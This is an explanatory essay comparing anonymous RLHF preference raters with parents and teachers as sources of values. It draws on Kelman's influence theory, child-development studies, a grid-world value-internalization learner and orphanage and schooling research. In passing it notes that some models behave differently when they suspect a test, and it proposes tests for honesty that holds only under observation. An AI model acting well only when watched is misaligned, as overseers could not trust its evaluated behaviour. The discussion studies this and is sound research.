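# Anonymous raters and lasting teachers: what relationships contribute to passing on values

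## How people are taught values and how preference data are collected

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then adjust how the model behaves, partly using preference data, which are records of which of two answers a person judged better. This person is called a rater (many papers use "annotator" or "labeller"). The best-known method for changing a model's behaviour based on raters' judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some of these judgments are moral, such as whether an answer deceives someone or helps a user do harm. Children also learn about deceit and harm from other people's reactions, but mostly from parents, relatives and schoolteachers who stay in their lives. Developmental psychology and machine learning both bear on what these lasting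 relationships contribute to a child's values and whether anything in model training contributes the same.

Suppose a six-year-old tells her father that she has brushed her teeth, but the brush is dry. He shows her the brush and sends her back. Two weeks later she blames her brother for a cracked lamp. By then her father has noticed that she lies when she expects shouting, so he tells her he saw the lamp fall and asks her to help him glue it. In the second month she owns up to losing a library book before anyone asks, and he thanks her before they talk about the fine. In the third month she tells a friend that his drawing is ugly. Her reason is that it is true, so her father has to explain that she can refuse to lie without saying everything she thinks. Each of his responses depends on the earlier ones and on his guess about why she lied, and she knows who is talking to her.

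Suppose a contractor logs on to compare answers from an AI assistant. In the first item, a user who wants to go to a football match asks for a note telling his boss he has a fever. Answer 1 is a convincing note. In Answer 2, the assistant offers to write a request for a day's leave that gives no reason. The contractor thinks for a few minutes, selects Answer 2 and types a line explaining why. She then moves on to the next item, which is about a spreadsheet.

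*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes its guidelines for collecting preference data in an appendix. Sixteen raters compared pairs of research reports, labelled "Report 1" and "Report 2", and had to choose one from each pair. Before the real batches, each rater practised on 20 pairs for which the researchers had already agreed on the answer. Raters also had to type the main reason for every choice, but the researchers kept the reasons for auditing and trained the model only on the verdicts. The model therefore never received the reasons, which a parent would explain to a child.

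### From a verdict to a changed model

Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, a model produces two outputs for the same prompt (something a user typed or might type), which is possible because its answers vary from one draw to the next, and a rater picks the better one. Second, the developer merges the raters' verdicts, and may take a majority vote where several raters judged the same pair. Third, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such verdicts for outputs that no rater has seen. Fourth, the first model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm shifts the first model's policy (how likely it is to give each response in each situation) towards answers with high scores.

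The reward model gives every output a single number. To connect these numbers with verdicts, developers commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A and B are two outputs for the same prompt, r_A and r_B are their scores, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. P is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when A's score is higher by 1, and 0.95 when it is higher by 3. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score can't be interpreted alone, and adding ten points to both scores doesn't change P.

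In the fever example, let A be the request for leave and B the invented illness, and suppose a half-trained reward model scores them 0.2 and 0.7. The formula then gives A a probability of about 0.38. The rater picked A, so training changes the reward model's parameters to make that choice more probable, which means raising r_A relative to r_B. The strength of this push equals the probability the model gave B, here 0.62. If the model had already given A a probability of 0.95, the push would have been only 0.05.

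For the last step developers usually maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

where x is a prompt, y is an answer, r(x, y) is its score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model as it stood before RLHF. The number β sets a price on drifting away from the earlier model. Developers charge that price because the reward model is unreliable on answers very unlike the ones raters saw.

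Neither expression has a symbol for the rater. The policy isn't trained directly on raters' verdicts either, since the reward model scores its answers in the last step. Coyne notes that some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the comparisons themselves. These methods have no symbol for the rater either.

### Who does the rating

In 2022 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recruited raters mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and later through the freelance site Upwork. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data, reports that these raters all lived in the United States, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. For its later models, Anthropic has used what it calls data work platforms, which find and manage the workers for it.

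Such intermediaries are now an industry. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, or roughly $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* reports that the company has more than 100,000 freelancers. The larger figure probably counts everyone registered and the smaller one those working in a given week, because Mercor's own weekly figure is about 30,000, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The feature also reports that Scale AI, a competitor, says it has more than 700,000 graduates. Edwin Chen, who runs another competitor, Surge AI, estimated in 2025 that it worked with over a million contractors, according to a company profile by AI Engineer. These are the companies'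 own numbers, and people sign up with several platforms, so adding them together would not give a reliable total.

Raters' expertise has changed since the days of Mechanical Turk. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reported that Mercor was paying doctors and lawyers, and that OpenAI was said to be working with Juilliard music students and former investment bankers. 凤凰网's list of recruits includes chefs, archivists and private detectives, and one advertisement sought an expert in the humour of North American teenagers.

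Raters are anonymous to the model, and in these projects their contracts also keep them from being told which model they are training. In 凤凰网's account, a former journalist identified by the pseudonym Katya signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software before she started. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". Workers who find out which company it is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues.

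El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa who also writes tasks for an AI model. As a social worker, she helped a family that was living in a car, seeing the children at school every two days and calling the mother every three or four. After several months, the family had a home. In the evenings, she works in a virtual team of 40, writing social-work tasks for the model based on fictional cases. A different team reviews the model's answers.

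Guidelines differ greatly on whose values a rater should pass on. Coyne quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying that they were aligning their 2022 model InstructGPT to their own preferences. They wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and chose raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with 75% as a soft threshold. Anthropic's team that year mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Surge AI had written safety guidelines, last updated in July 2024, on topics such as medical advice and hate speech, according to Futurism. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, paid $28 to $90 an hour, who were told to follow their own opinion. A parent normally passes on something the parent believes, whereas a rater who applies a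 guideline may carefully pass on a stranger's values without believing in them.

It is harder to say how far models have taken over the judging. In AI feedback, a model compares outputs, usually against written principles. Coyne calls this a major new trend and reports that initial studies found it about as good as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, at lower cost. Yet Anthropic's account of Claude 3 lists choosing preferred outputs among its data workers' tasks. Its 2025 account of Claude 4 is similar, and does not quantify how the work is divided between people and models. Reporting from 2026 shows more clearly that paid workers' tasks have changed. According to 凤凰网, many now write rubrics, which are itemised lists of what a good answer must contain, along with ideal answers and "stumpers", requests that the current model fails. One rubric can be used to grade any number of outputs,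 and the grader can be a model. On this evidence, AI feedback has replaced some human judgments but not the workers, many of whom now write the standards that others apply.

The platforms forbid workers to use AI because they sell verified human judgment, but AI can still shape the work that people submit. One retail specialist, whose time allowance per task fell from eight hours to three and a half, turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to stump them.

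### What "anonymous and one-shot" leaves out

The contractor who compares two answers is an idealization. According to Futurism, a video editor told the *Wall Street Journal* that she had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed 7 internal and 40 external annotators for about a year as they created multi-turn conversations. The internal group could ask the researchers questions and get immediate, personal replies. The external group sent questions through an intermediary, who met the researchers weekly and decided how to pass on the answers.

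That arrangement gives annotators a continuing relationship with researchers, but not with the model. Many workers lack even this. Longreads excerpts an essay by a screenwriter who was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a project whose client cut the time for each task while the workforce tripled.

"Anonymous and one-shot" also combines three properties that can occur separately. First, the learner may not know who judged, as when an author's paper goes back to the same unnamed referee three times, though much carries over between rounds. Second, nothing may carry over from one judgment to the next, as when a driving examiner gives her name but doesn't remember the candidate's last attempt. Third, the judge may assess only the output, not the learner. An exam marker scores the script, whereas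 a tutor can tell the candidate that she has been avoiding geometry since October.

Raters are almost always anonymous in RLHF, because the usual training signal doesn't include their identity. This isn't mathematically necessary. Coyne discusses "jury learning", a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues that models each annotator individually, so that a developer can decide whose judgments count and in what proportion.

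A good deal does carry over. The model's parameters persist, and each update builds on the last. A rater with six months' experience has learned the guidelines and perhaps the typical faults of chatbots. But the rater has no history with this particular model. The two answers on the screen come with no record of whether the model made the same mistake last week, or whether last week's answers even came from the same model. People who write stumpers are a partial exception, because they have to find out what the current version gets wrong.

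Raters who score longer conversations are still judging only the model's output. In *InterMT* (2025), a project on exchanges that mix text and images, raters scored single turns on four dimensions and the whole conversation on five, and the researchers also collected written comments. All of these judgments were about a transcript, so a rater who thought the model had become more honest over several months would have had nowhere to record that.

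These distinctions matter because each property would need a different remedy. Attaching raters' names to their verdicts would end anonymity, but the raters still wouldn't remember the model, and a rater who did remember it could still be a stranger to it. Any or none of these properties might matter for internalization (holding a value so that it guides behaviour in new situations, without surveillance or reward).

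### Teaching outside the Western household

The father in the opening example deserves some of the same scepticism. He comes from a familiar kind of household, but he would look odd in much of the world. The anthropologist David Lancy, who did fieldwork among the Kpelle of Liberia, has argued in *The Anthropology of Childhood* (2008) and later work that adults rarely teach children deliberately in most of the societies that ethnographers have described. Children learn by watching, playing at adult work, running errands and copying slightly older children. Many adults in these societies think that children will learn when they have the sense to, and that explaining is wasted effort.

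Other anthropologists dispute how rare teaching is. Barry Hewlett and Casey Roulette (2016) filmed infants among the Aka, foragers in Central Africa, and reported that teaching was common. Their definition included brief acts such as pointing or demonstrating, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as teaching. Lancy's generalisation also seems to fit manners and morals less well than practical skills. Jean Briggs, in *Inuit Morality Play* (1998), described Inuit adults who would playfully ask a small child why she did not kill her baby brother, and leave her to work out what was wrong with the question. This is deliberate moral teaching, though very different from the explanation in the glued lamp example.

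Children also usually have more than one teacher. Edward Tronick, Gilda Morelli and Steve Winn reported in 1987 that infants among the Efe, foragers of the Ituri forest in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, moved between many caregivers during a day and nursed from women other than their mothers. Sarah Hrdy's *Mothers and Others* (2009) gathers similar evidence and argues that shared care is very old in the human lineage. Having many teachers is therefore less of a difference between models and children than it first appears. But a child's dozen caregivers will recognise her the next morning and talk to each other about her, and a model with thousands of raters has no equivalent.

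Lancy's work raises the possibility that children get a good part of their values from watching how others behave. If so, this complicates the comparison between raters and teachers, because the closer counterpart in a language model is the first stage of training, on human text, which ends before raters are involved.

### From the child machine to model raising

Alan Turing compared training a machine to bringing up a child in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. Drechsler and Plump (2026) point out in *Formal Raising* that Turing's paper already contains much of the later discussion: the split between a "child programme" and an "education process", the use of reward and punishment as only one part of education, and a teacher who may not understand what goes on inside the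 pupil.

Turing wanted teachers to use more than reward and punishment, partly because these convey so little information. If the teacher has no other channel, he argued, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess. A preference comparison is similarly limited. It answers one either-or question, so it carries at most one bit, and 100,000 comparisons carry at most about 12 kilobytes. Each bit may teach a model more than it would teach Turing's child, since it selects among answers that the model can already write. Turing also took Helen Keller's education as evidence that teaching can succeed whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions, by whatever means.

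Seventy-five years later, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) revived the idea for language models in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They argue that because developers add values only after building capabilities, the values are easily removed. They would rewrite the text of the first training stage so that the model learns values along with knowledge from the start. All of it would be presented as the experience of one continuous "I", which might read *Moby Dick* or talk with a grandfather about kindness. The material would progress from simple to hard, with definitions of honesty early on and dilemmas in journalism or medicine much later.

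The proposal is untested and meant as food for thought. It also resembles child-rearing less than its name suggests. The grandfather is a character in a script, and the model learns to predict his lines. He does not hear what the model says or change his approach when it goes wrong. In practice, an existing model would rewrite the corpus and pass on the values it picked up in its own post-training. If that training was RLHF, the grandfather's values would come indirectly from the raters.

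Drechsler and Plump accept the developmental picture but object that nobody could inspect values conveyed this way. They propose writing selected values as properties that a program can check, each with a priority and, for some, the status of a strict rule. The program compares two possible actions at the highest priority where they differ. In their main example, an attacker asks where a person is. Telling the truth violates the protection of life, at priority 100, and giving false information violates truthfulness, at priority 50, so the program chooses the lie and still records it as a lie. When two actions tie, the program reports that it cannot decide, and a human teacher can supply a new example or property.

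The working part is a short C program that ranks actions someone has already described to it. They leave open the separate problem of recognising a lie in an ordinary conversation, and they sketch the loop back into training without running it. Still, the teacher's job in this sketch depends on what the learner has failed to settle, which is not the case with a batch of comparisons or a scripted grandfather. In their outlook they add a strict rule that only authenticated teachers may change the priorities. They mean it as a security measure, but it would also require the system to check the teacher's identity.

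## What counts as internalizing a value, and the argument that it takes a relationship

The father who glued the lamp wants his daughter to be honest when he is out of the room, and still honest when she is forty. She could fall short of this in three ways. She may tell the truth only because she expects him to find out if she lies. She may tell it because her family does, and feel no need to among friends who bluff. Or she may be able to recite the rule against lying and his reasons for it, but never act on it. Psychologists distinguish these cases in slightly different ways, and the differences affect what it would mean for a language model to have a value.

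### Compliance, identification and internalization

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman began by distinguishing public conformity from private agreement. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes an experiment from his doctorate in which seventh-grade pupils met an argument about comic books that contradicted their own view, and then wrote essays on the subject. One group had firm instructions to support the argument and a guaranteed, attractive reward for doing so, while another had far more freedom. The rewarded group's essays agreed with the argument more often, but questionnaires from before and after showed that the freer group's opinions had moved further, which suggests that the reward, if anything, hindered persuasion.

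Some cases didn't fit the split. Religious converts, and prisoners who had gone through "thought reform" in China, really believed what they now professed, but their new beliefs remained separate from the rest of their values and needed constant outside support. To account for these cases, Kelman (1961), in *Processes of Opinion Change*, distinguished three processes. In compliance, a person accepts influence to get a favourable reaction, such as a reward or approval. In identification, the person accepts it because it belongs to a relationship that is part of how they see themselves. They may want to be like the other person, or to meet the expectations of a role such as friend or patient. In internalization, the person accepts it because its content fits values they already hold.

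| Process | What gives the influencer power | When the new behaviour appears |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Control over rewards and punishments | When the influencer can observe it |
| Identification | Attractiveness: qualities that make a continued relationship desirable | When the person has the relationship or role in mind |
| Internalization | Credibility: the influencer probably knows the truth and would tell it | When the issue touches the person's values |

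Internalization in this sense need not be rational or good. Kelman counts it as internalization when an authoritarian takes up racist attitudes because they suit a paranoid view of the world. People also tend to alter what they internalize to fit themselves, so a teacher shouldn't expect an exact copy. Authorities may not even want people to internalize their standards. In a passage Kelman reprints from his 1989 book with Lee Hamilton, people who have internalized a society's standards are "excessively" socialized from the authorities' point of view, because they judge each order for themselves. A developer who wants a model to accept correction might have the same reservation.

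### The attractive speaker and the credible one

Kelman (1958) reported the first test of the theory in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*. Black college freshmen listened to one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker was presented as having control over rewards and punishments, one as attractive in Kelman's sense, one as credible, and the fourth, for comparison, as low on all three.

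The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires. When they answered the first, the speaker was fresh in their minds and could check their answers. When they answered the second, the speaker was still in their minds but couldn't check. By the third, the speaker was no longer in their minds and couldn't check. A drop in agreement with the speaker between the first and second questionnaires would mean that an opinion depended on surveillance, and a drop between the second and third would mean that it depended on thinking about the speaker.

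The results matched the table. Students who had heard the speaker with control over rewards showed the new opinion only under surveillance. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed it whenever they had him in mind, whether or not they were being watched. Those who had heard the credible speaker showed it under all three conditions.

A second experiment, from 1960, changed the message instead of the speaker. Some listeners heard that groups they admired supported a new programme of science teaching and that groups they disliked opposed it. Others heard how the programme would serve personal responsibility, a value they cared about. Listeners who heard the second version formed opinions that depended less on thinking about the speaker, and they extended those opinions more readily to other issues.

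This is awkward for the view that lasting relationships make values last, because the speaker whose appeal lay in a desirable relationship produced identification, while the speaker who was merely believable produced internalization. Kelman even used children's adoption of their parents' attitudes as an example of identification, calling it "normal, and probably essential" to the growth of personality. On that reading, the girl learns from the glued lamp to be her father's daughter, which isn't yet the same as being honest. Kelman also noticed that in group psychotherapy, the features of a session that best help a patient change in the room can keep the change from carrying over into ordinary life.

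One reply is that a child gets much of her evidence about whether her father is knowledgeable and truthful by living with him. A relationship could therefore lead to internalization by making the teacher credible, even if affection alone leads to identification. The other reply is that internalization, as Kelman defines it, requires existing values that the new one fits. A toddler has few, and identification may supply them. Kelman did say that compliance, identification and internalization rarely occur in pure form.

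His experiments can't show whether internalizing a value takes a relationship, because the students had no relationship with the speaker, a stranger they heard on tape. "Attractive" described a relationship they might have liked to have. They also risked nothing by giving their opinions about public policy on paper, whereas someone who admits to breaking a lamp may get into trouble.

### What willing children do

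Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, observed 108 children in Iowa with their mothers at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. The mothers gave them the dull task of tidying up a great many toys, and forbade them to touch a shelf of very attractive ones. Observers coded the children's behaviour in 30-second segments.

Some children moved from one pile of toys to the next unprompted, or looked at the shelf, said "no touch" and turned away. The researchers called this committed compliance. Children showing situational compliance cooperated half-heartedly and went back to playing once their mother stopped prompting, or left the shelf when told to but soon returned to hover near it. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, trace the contrast to Eleanor Maccoby, who had distinguished a willing stance towards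 parents from merely yielding to pressure.

Both kinds of compliance happened with the mother in the room, so the researchers tested internalization separately. The mother repeated the rule about the shelf, gave the child a boring sorting task and went next door for eight minutes. After the first minute, an unfamiliar woman came in, played with three toys, which probably tempted the child, and left. Committed compliance was associated with better behaviour while the mother was away, but situational compliance was not.

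The observations also suggest that "internalized" is too coarse a word, because a child can internalize "don't touch" long before "clean up". At 45 months, the children showed committed compliance in 85% of the segments about forbidden toys but only 29% of those about tidying. When their mothers left them to finish tidying alone, they eagerly picked up toys about a quarter of the time.

Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow described how a value gets from parent to child in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values* (1994). The child must perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it. She is more likely to perceive it accurately when it is clear, consistent and within her understanding. Acceptance depends more on whether the demand seems fair, whether she wants to go along with this parent, and whether she feels the value is her own. Either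 step can fail while the other succeeds. The six-year-old who told her friend that his drawing was ugly had accepted her father's message but misread it, taking "don't lie" to mean "say everything you think".

Preference data are easy to misread. When the contractor chose the honest request for leave over the invented fever, the choice fitted both a preference for honesty and a preference for notes that don't mention illness. More comparisons can narrow this down. Acceptance is harder to apply to machine training, because a training update changes a model's parameters whether or not the lesson fits what the model learned before, and the model has no chance to decline it. Either machine training produces acceptance automatically, or nothing in it corresponds to acceptance. Much of the disagreement about raters and teachers depends on which of these one believes.

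### Tests that a model could pass or fail

Kelman and Kochanska both define their terms partly by motive, and a model's motives are hard to establish. Asking the model doesn't help much, since training also shaped what it says about itself. But Kelman inferred the process by which his students had changed their minds from the conditions under which the new opinion appeared, without relying on asking them why. A tester can do the same with a model.

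One way to test whether a model has internalized a value is to put it in a new situation. If a model learned honesty from comparisons about notes to employers and claims in essays, the tester could put it in charge of a small firm's accounts, let it make a costly mistake, and see whether it reports the mistake unasked. Kochanska's results suggest testing duties as well as prohibitions, because a model that never states a falsehood may still fail to report its errors. It is hard to know, though, what counts as new to a model trained on much of the internet.

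Some models behave differently when they take a situation for training or a test, and they may do so even when the prompt looks ordinary. Kelman's third questionnaire suggests that a tester could also remove reminders of the role, including the assistant's name, the developer's name and the usual instructions about how an assistant behaves. A model that stayed honest without monitoring but not without these reminders would resemble Kelman's second group of students.

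**Pressure to act otherwise.** A user could test the value by pleading, threatening, or insisting that everyone exaggerates on these forms. But people can act against an internalized value when another of their values outweighs it. In Drechsler and Plump's example of the attacker looking for a victim, a lie wouldn't show that the speaker doesn't care about truth. The test therefore needs pressure that gives no good reason to act otherwise, such as the same request repeated ten times.

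**Later training that rewards the opposite.** The tester could train the model on examples that reward deceit and count how many it takes before the model stops being honest. This test has the weakest human counterpart, because a person can quit a job that rewards lying but a model can't leave a training run. Enough training would presumably overwrite any value, but comparing two models that started out equally honest and had learned honesty in different ways could be informative. If one needs ten times as many examples before it becomes deceitful, its honesty was more firmly connected to something else in the model.

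### A learner that keeps its caregiver's reward

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built a small artificial learner to study how behaviour persists after the person who rewarded it is gone. The learner moves around a five-by-five grid with a green square and three obstacles in random places. Each step forward subtracts 0.045 from its reward, and reaching the green square adds 0.4 while a simulated caregiver is present. The environment itself gives no reward for reaching the green square, so the square's value is purely social.

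An ordinary reinforcement learner mastered the task, but the number of goals it reached soon fell to zero after the caregiver left at 6,000 episodes. This happened because a four-step trip earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 with the caregiver there and −0.18 without, so the best policy once the caregiver leaves is to stay put.

The researchers' remedy was a second network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward and takes over when the caregiver is gone. The learner's total payoff at each moment is

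U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

where R_e is reward from the environment (here, the cost of stepping), R_s is the caregiver's reward, R_i is the predicted reward, and P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent. With this addition, the learner went on reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It also coped with change. After practising with one obstacle, it taught itself to handle five using only its internal reward, and did about as well as a learner that still had a real caregiver. In another version the caregiver rewarded it only when a second player reached the green square, which couldn't happen until the learner had moved a boulder out of that player's way. It kept helping after the caregiver had left.

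When the researchers trained the predicting network on only a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose while its visits to the green square fell. The learner had started circling in loops that the faulty predictor scored highly.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that their predictor resembles the reward model in RLHF, with raters in the caregiver's role. But their learner never stops learning, so it keeps a behaviour only if further learning doesn't erase it. Developers usually release a chatbot without its reward model and with its parameters fixed, and it keeps its habits because nothing is changing them. Its continued politeness after the ratings end is therefore no evidence of internalization.

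The grid learner does well on two of the four tests, new situations and the caregiver's absence, at least within its tiny world. The researchers didn't try the other two, but the formula suggests how they would turn out. A large enough reward from the environment for avoiding the green square would outweigh the internal reward. If a second caregiver arrived with opposite wishes, P would return to 1 and the internal reward would drop out of the sum, so the first caregiver's values would have no influence while the second one stayed.

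The caregiver is also a limited teacher. It sends one number and doesn't detect what the learner finds difficult, and a thousand strangers applying the same rule could replace it without changing the learner's results. Time spent together matters only because it provides more data. Each doubling of the rewards observed cut the predictor's error roughly tenfold. The researchers propose that a learner is ready for independence when one more reward would improve its predictor too little to justify providing it. If a lasting teacher contributed nothing else, raters could match it by supplying enough ratings.

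### The argument from relationships

The case against anonymous raters as teachers of values starts from five relational ingredients of teaching, which can be present or absent separately: continuity (the same teacher meets the same pupil repeatedly), pupil modelling (the teacher keeps an estimate of what the pupil knows, does and intends), adjustment of the teaching to that estimate, trust, and warmth.

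1. People internalize values because of relational ingredients.
2. Preference data lack these ingredients.
3. Nothing else in the training of a model does the same work.
4. So preference data yield compliance at best.

Kelman's credible speaker counts against a strong version of premise 1. He had no history with the students, knew nothing about them individually and couldn't adjust to them, yet the opinion he passed on still passed the test of the third questionnaire. He had at most one of the five ingredients, trust. A defender can answer that his message appealed to values the students had got from people who raised them. That seems right, but it limits the premise to early or basic values. Evidence about children could weaken the premise more. Kochanska and Aksan attribute differences in conscience to temperament as well as upbringing, and if temperament explained nearly all of the difference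 between children with attentive parents and children without, the ingredients would contribute little.

Premise 2 is a claim about how developers collect data, so anyone can check it against a particular project. It fits the contractor with her two answers well. It would be false of a project whose raters followed one model through successive versions, remembered its earlier mistakes and used them to choose what to ask next, provided that some of this reached the model. A rater's private knowledge of the model's history makes no difference if she submits the same verdict a newcomer would have given.

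The important words in premise 3 are "the same work". If a lasting teacher helps mainly because repetition and adjustment convey the message accurately, a very large number of varied comparisons might do the same without a relationship, as they did for the grid learner's predictor. If a teacher mainly helps the learner accept the value, it is less clear what could replace the teacher, or whether a model needs a replacement. Another candidate is the human text a model learns from before any rater sees its output, which might supply the existing values that Kelman thought a new value must fit. The premise would be hard to defend if a model trained on pooled verdicts from strangers passed the four tests about as well as people do.

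The conclusion also assumes a motive by using the word "compliance". Kelman's compliant person wants a reaction from someone. A released model that declines to write the fever note may have no such motive. It may be acting from habit, which is neither compliance nor internalization, or from something like identification with the role of assistant. The argument is safer if its conclusion only predicts behaviour, namely that a model trained on preference data will act well where it finds signs of observation or of its usual role, and less well elsewhere.

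A direct experiment would train two copies of one model. One copy would learn from a single teacher who stayed, tracked its errors and chose each lesson based on them, and the other from the same number of verdicts by strangers on unrelated items. Both would then take the four tests. If the first copy did clearly better, that would support the argument, but the researchers would still have to find out which part of the teaching helped, since well-chosen lessons might work even if a different stranger delivered each one. If the copies did equally well, defenders of premise 1 could keep their claim about children, but they would need another reason to worry about raters.

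## Having the same teacher over time

Continuity, meaning that the same teacher meets the same pupil repeatedly, is the easiest of the five relational ingredients to measure, because a researcher can count the months or look up who taught whom. It is less obvious why continuity would help, since pupils don't learn just because time passes. The father in the opening example provides at least four things by staying.

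The father gets to know his daughter over time, so when the lamp breaks he can guess that she lies when she expects shouting. He also applies roughly the same standard each time, whereas a child who moves between adults with different views on fibbing may learn only which adult to avoid. When his advice goes wrong, as when she followed it and insulted her friend's drawing, he has to deal with the result, which a teacher who had left would not. She is also attached to him, in the psychological sense of having a lasting bond with a particular person she turns to for comfort, and this gives her a reason to care how he reacts.

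Staying doesn't guarantee any of these. A father can live with a child for years without paying attention, or change the rules with his mood. Some of them can also exist without anyone staying. A teacher can learn about a new pupil from her school file, and a written code can keep a standard steady while the staff change. So even good evidence that continuity helps children wouldn't show which of the four caused the benefit, and a developer who wanted to copy it would need to know.

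### Three orphanages in St. Petersburg

The most direct evidence comes from Baby Homes, the Russian state institutions for children up to age four. The homes in St. Petersburg provided adequate food, medical care and toys. But a child there met 60 to 100 caregivers in about two years and rarely saw the same one two days in a row. The caregivers mostly did their work perfunctorily.

*Caregiver Sensitivity and Consistency and Children's Prior Family Experience* (Hawk, McCall and colleagues, 2018) followed 285 children in three of these homes. The comparison home, with 95 children, carried on as before. In the training-only home, with 104, caregivers learned to be warmer, respond to what each child was doing and let children choose their own activities, but their irregular shifts did not change. The combined home, with 86, gave caregivers the same training and also reorganized the staffing.

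The reorganization cut the home's groups from 10–14 children to 5–7 and gave each group two primary caregivers, whose staggered shifts kept one of them present for nearly all of the children's waking hours. Children stayed in one group until they left, instead of moving to a new ward as they grew. The home also set aside two hours a day for play that visitors and specialists could not interrupt. Children in the combined home saw about six caregivers a month, compared with 10 to 12 in the other two homes. But a child who stayed there for 19 months or more still had about 30 caregivers, so the study tested lower turnover rather than anything like having a parent.

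Independent examiners tested the children with the Battelle Developmental Inventory, which has separate scales for personal-social skills (such as showing affection and telling familiar people from strangers), communication and cognition. A child's score is her developmental age divided by her real age, times 100. A ten-month-old who performs like a typical seven-month-old scores 70. A child's score can therefore fall while she is still gaining skills, if she gains them more slowly than she ages.

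The cleanest comparison concerns the 195 children who came from a hospital in their first three months and had never lived with a family. In the comparison home, their personal-social scores fell by 2.20 points a month and their communication scores by 2.67, while their cognitive scores barely moved. The other two homes did better by these amounts:

| Points gained per month, relative to the comparison home | Personal-social | Communication | Cognitive |
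|---|---|---|---|
| Training-only home | 3.33 | 2.52 | 3.22 |
| Combined home | 5.34 | 4.44 | 1.91 |

Training alone stopped the decline in personal-social skills and communication and raised cognitive scores. Adding steadier staffing raised personal-social scores by a further 2.01 points a month, or about one standard deviation (15 points on this scale) after eight months. It had no detectable effect on cognitive scores, since the difference between 3.22 and 1.91 could easily be due to chance. Hawk and colleagues conclude that sensitive care matters more for early cognitive development and consistent care matters more for social and emotional development.

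The pattern fits that conclusion, but the design can't establish it. There was only one home per condition, so the effects of the treatment can't be separated from those of the building or its director. The combined home also halved the number of children per caregiver, and the extra attention may have helped the children regardless of who gave it. The most serious problem is that caregivers' sensitivity rose most in the combined home. Staff in both trained homes improved on a test of the course material after the course, but observers rated the behavior of caregivers in the combined home higher from the first year on. Staff in the training-only home overtook the comparison home only in the second year, partly because the comparison home got worse. Perhaps it is hard to respond sensitively to one of a dozen infants you haven't seen for days. If so, continuity helped by making good care possible,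 which is different from children needing a familiar caregiver.

Part of the improvement in both trained homes may also have been catching up, because their children began about a standard deviation below those in the comparison home on personal-social skills. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two trained homes, whose children started at the same level.

Hawk and colleagues looked for further support among children who had lived with a family before they arrived. In the combined home, children who had spent nine months or more in a family had higher personal-social scores at the outset than other children there, but no higher cognitive scores. This fits the idea that even a flawed family provides consistency. But in the other two homes, children with that much family life had no such advantage over children with none, and nobody knew how the families had treated the children.

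Some of the difference may have lasted. *The development of children placed into different types of Russian families* followed up children who had left the three homes, when they were between 18 months and nearly 11 years old. Their new parents rated them, and the ratings showed fewer differences than the researchers expected from how much the children had differed when they left. But children from the most improved home were rated as less aggressive and defiant, and less likely to be overly friendly with strangers.

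### A second year with the same schoolteacher

Schools offer far larger samples but much less continuity. Some keep a class with one teacher for two or more years, which is called looping. Many more pupils have the same teacher again because she has moved up a grade or teaches several grades.

*Second Time's the Charm?* (Wedenoja, Papay and Kraft, 2022) uses the records of 1.3 million Tennessee pupils in grades 3 to 11. Having a teacher for a second time raised test scores by 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to roughly the 51st. Absences fell by 0.5%, and the chance of being suspended during the year fell by one percentage point, or about a tenth. Test scores rose most among pupils who already did well, while behaviour improved most among boys of colour, whose absences fell by about 3%.

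Selection could bias such a comparison, because a pupil and teacher who get on may arrange to stay together and would have done well anyway. Wedenoja and colleagues therefore compared each pupil's years with a repeat teacher to the same pupil's years without one. They also looked only at schools with a single teacher for the grade and subject, where nobody could choose. Test scores rose there too, although the smaller sample left the results for behaviour uncertain. In another check, they left out teachers who had changed grade, since these teachers might have moved to follow a class they liked, and the findings were much the same.

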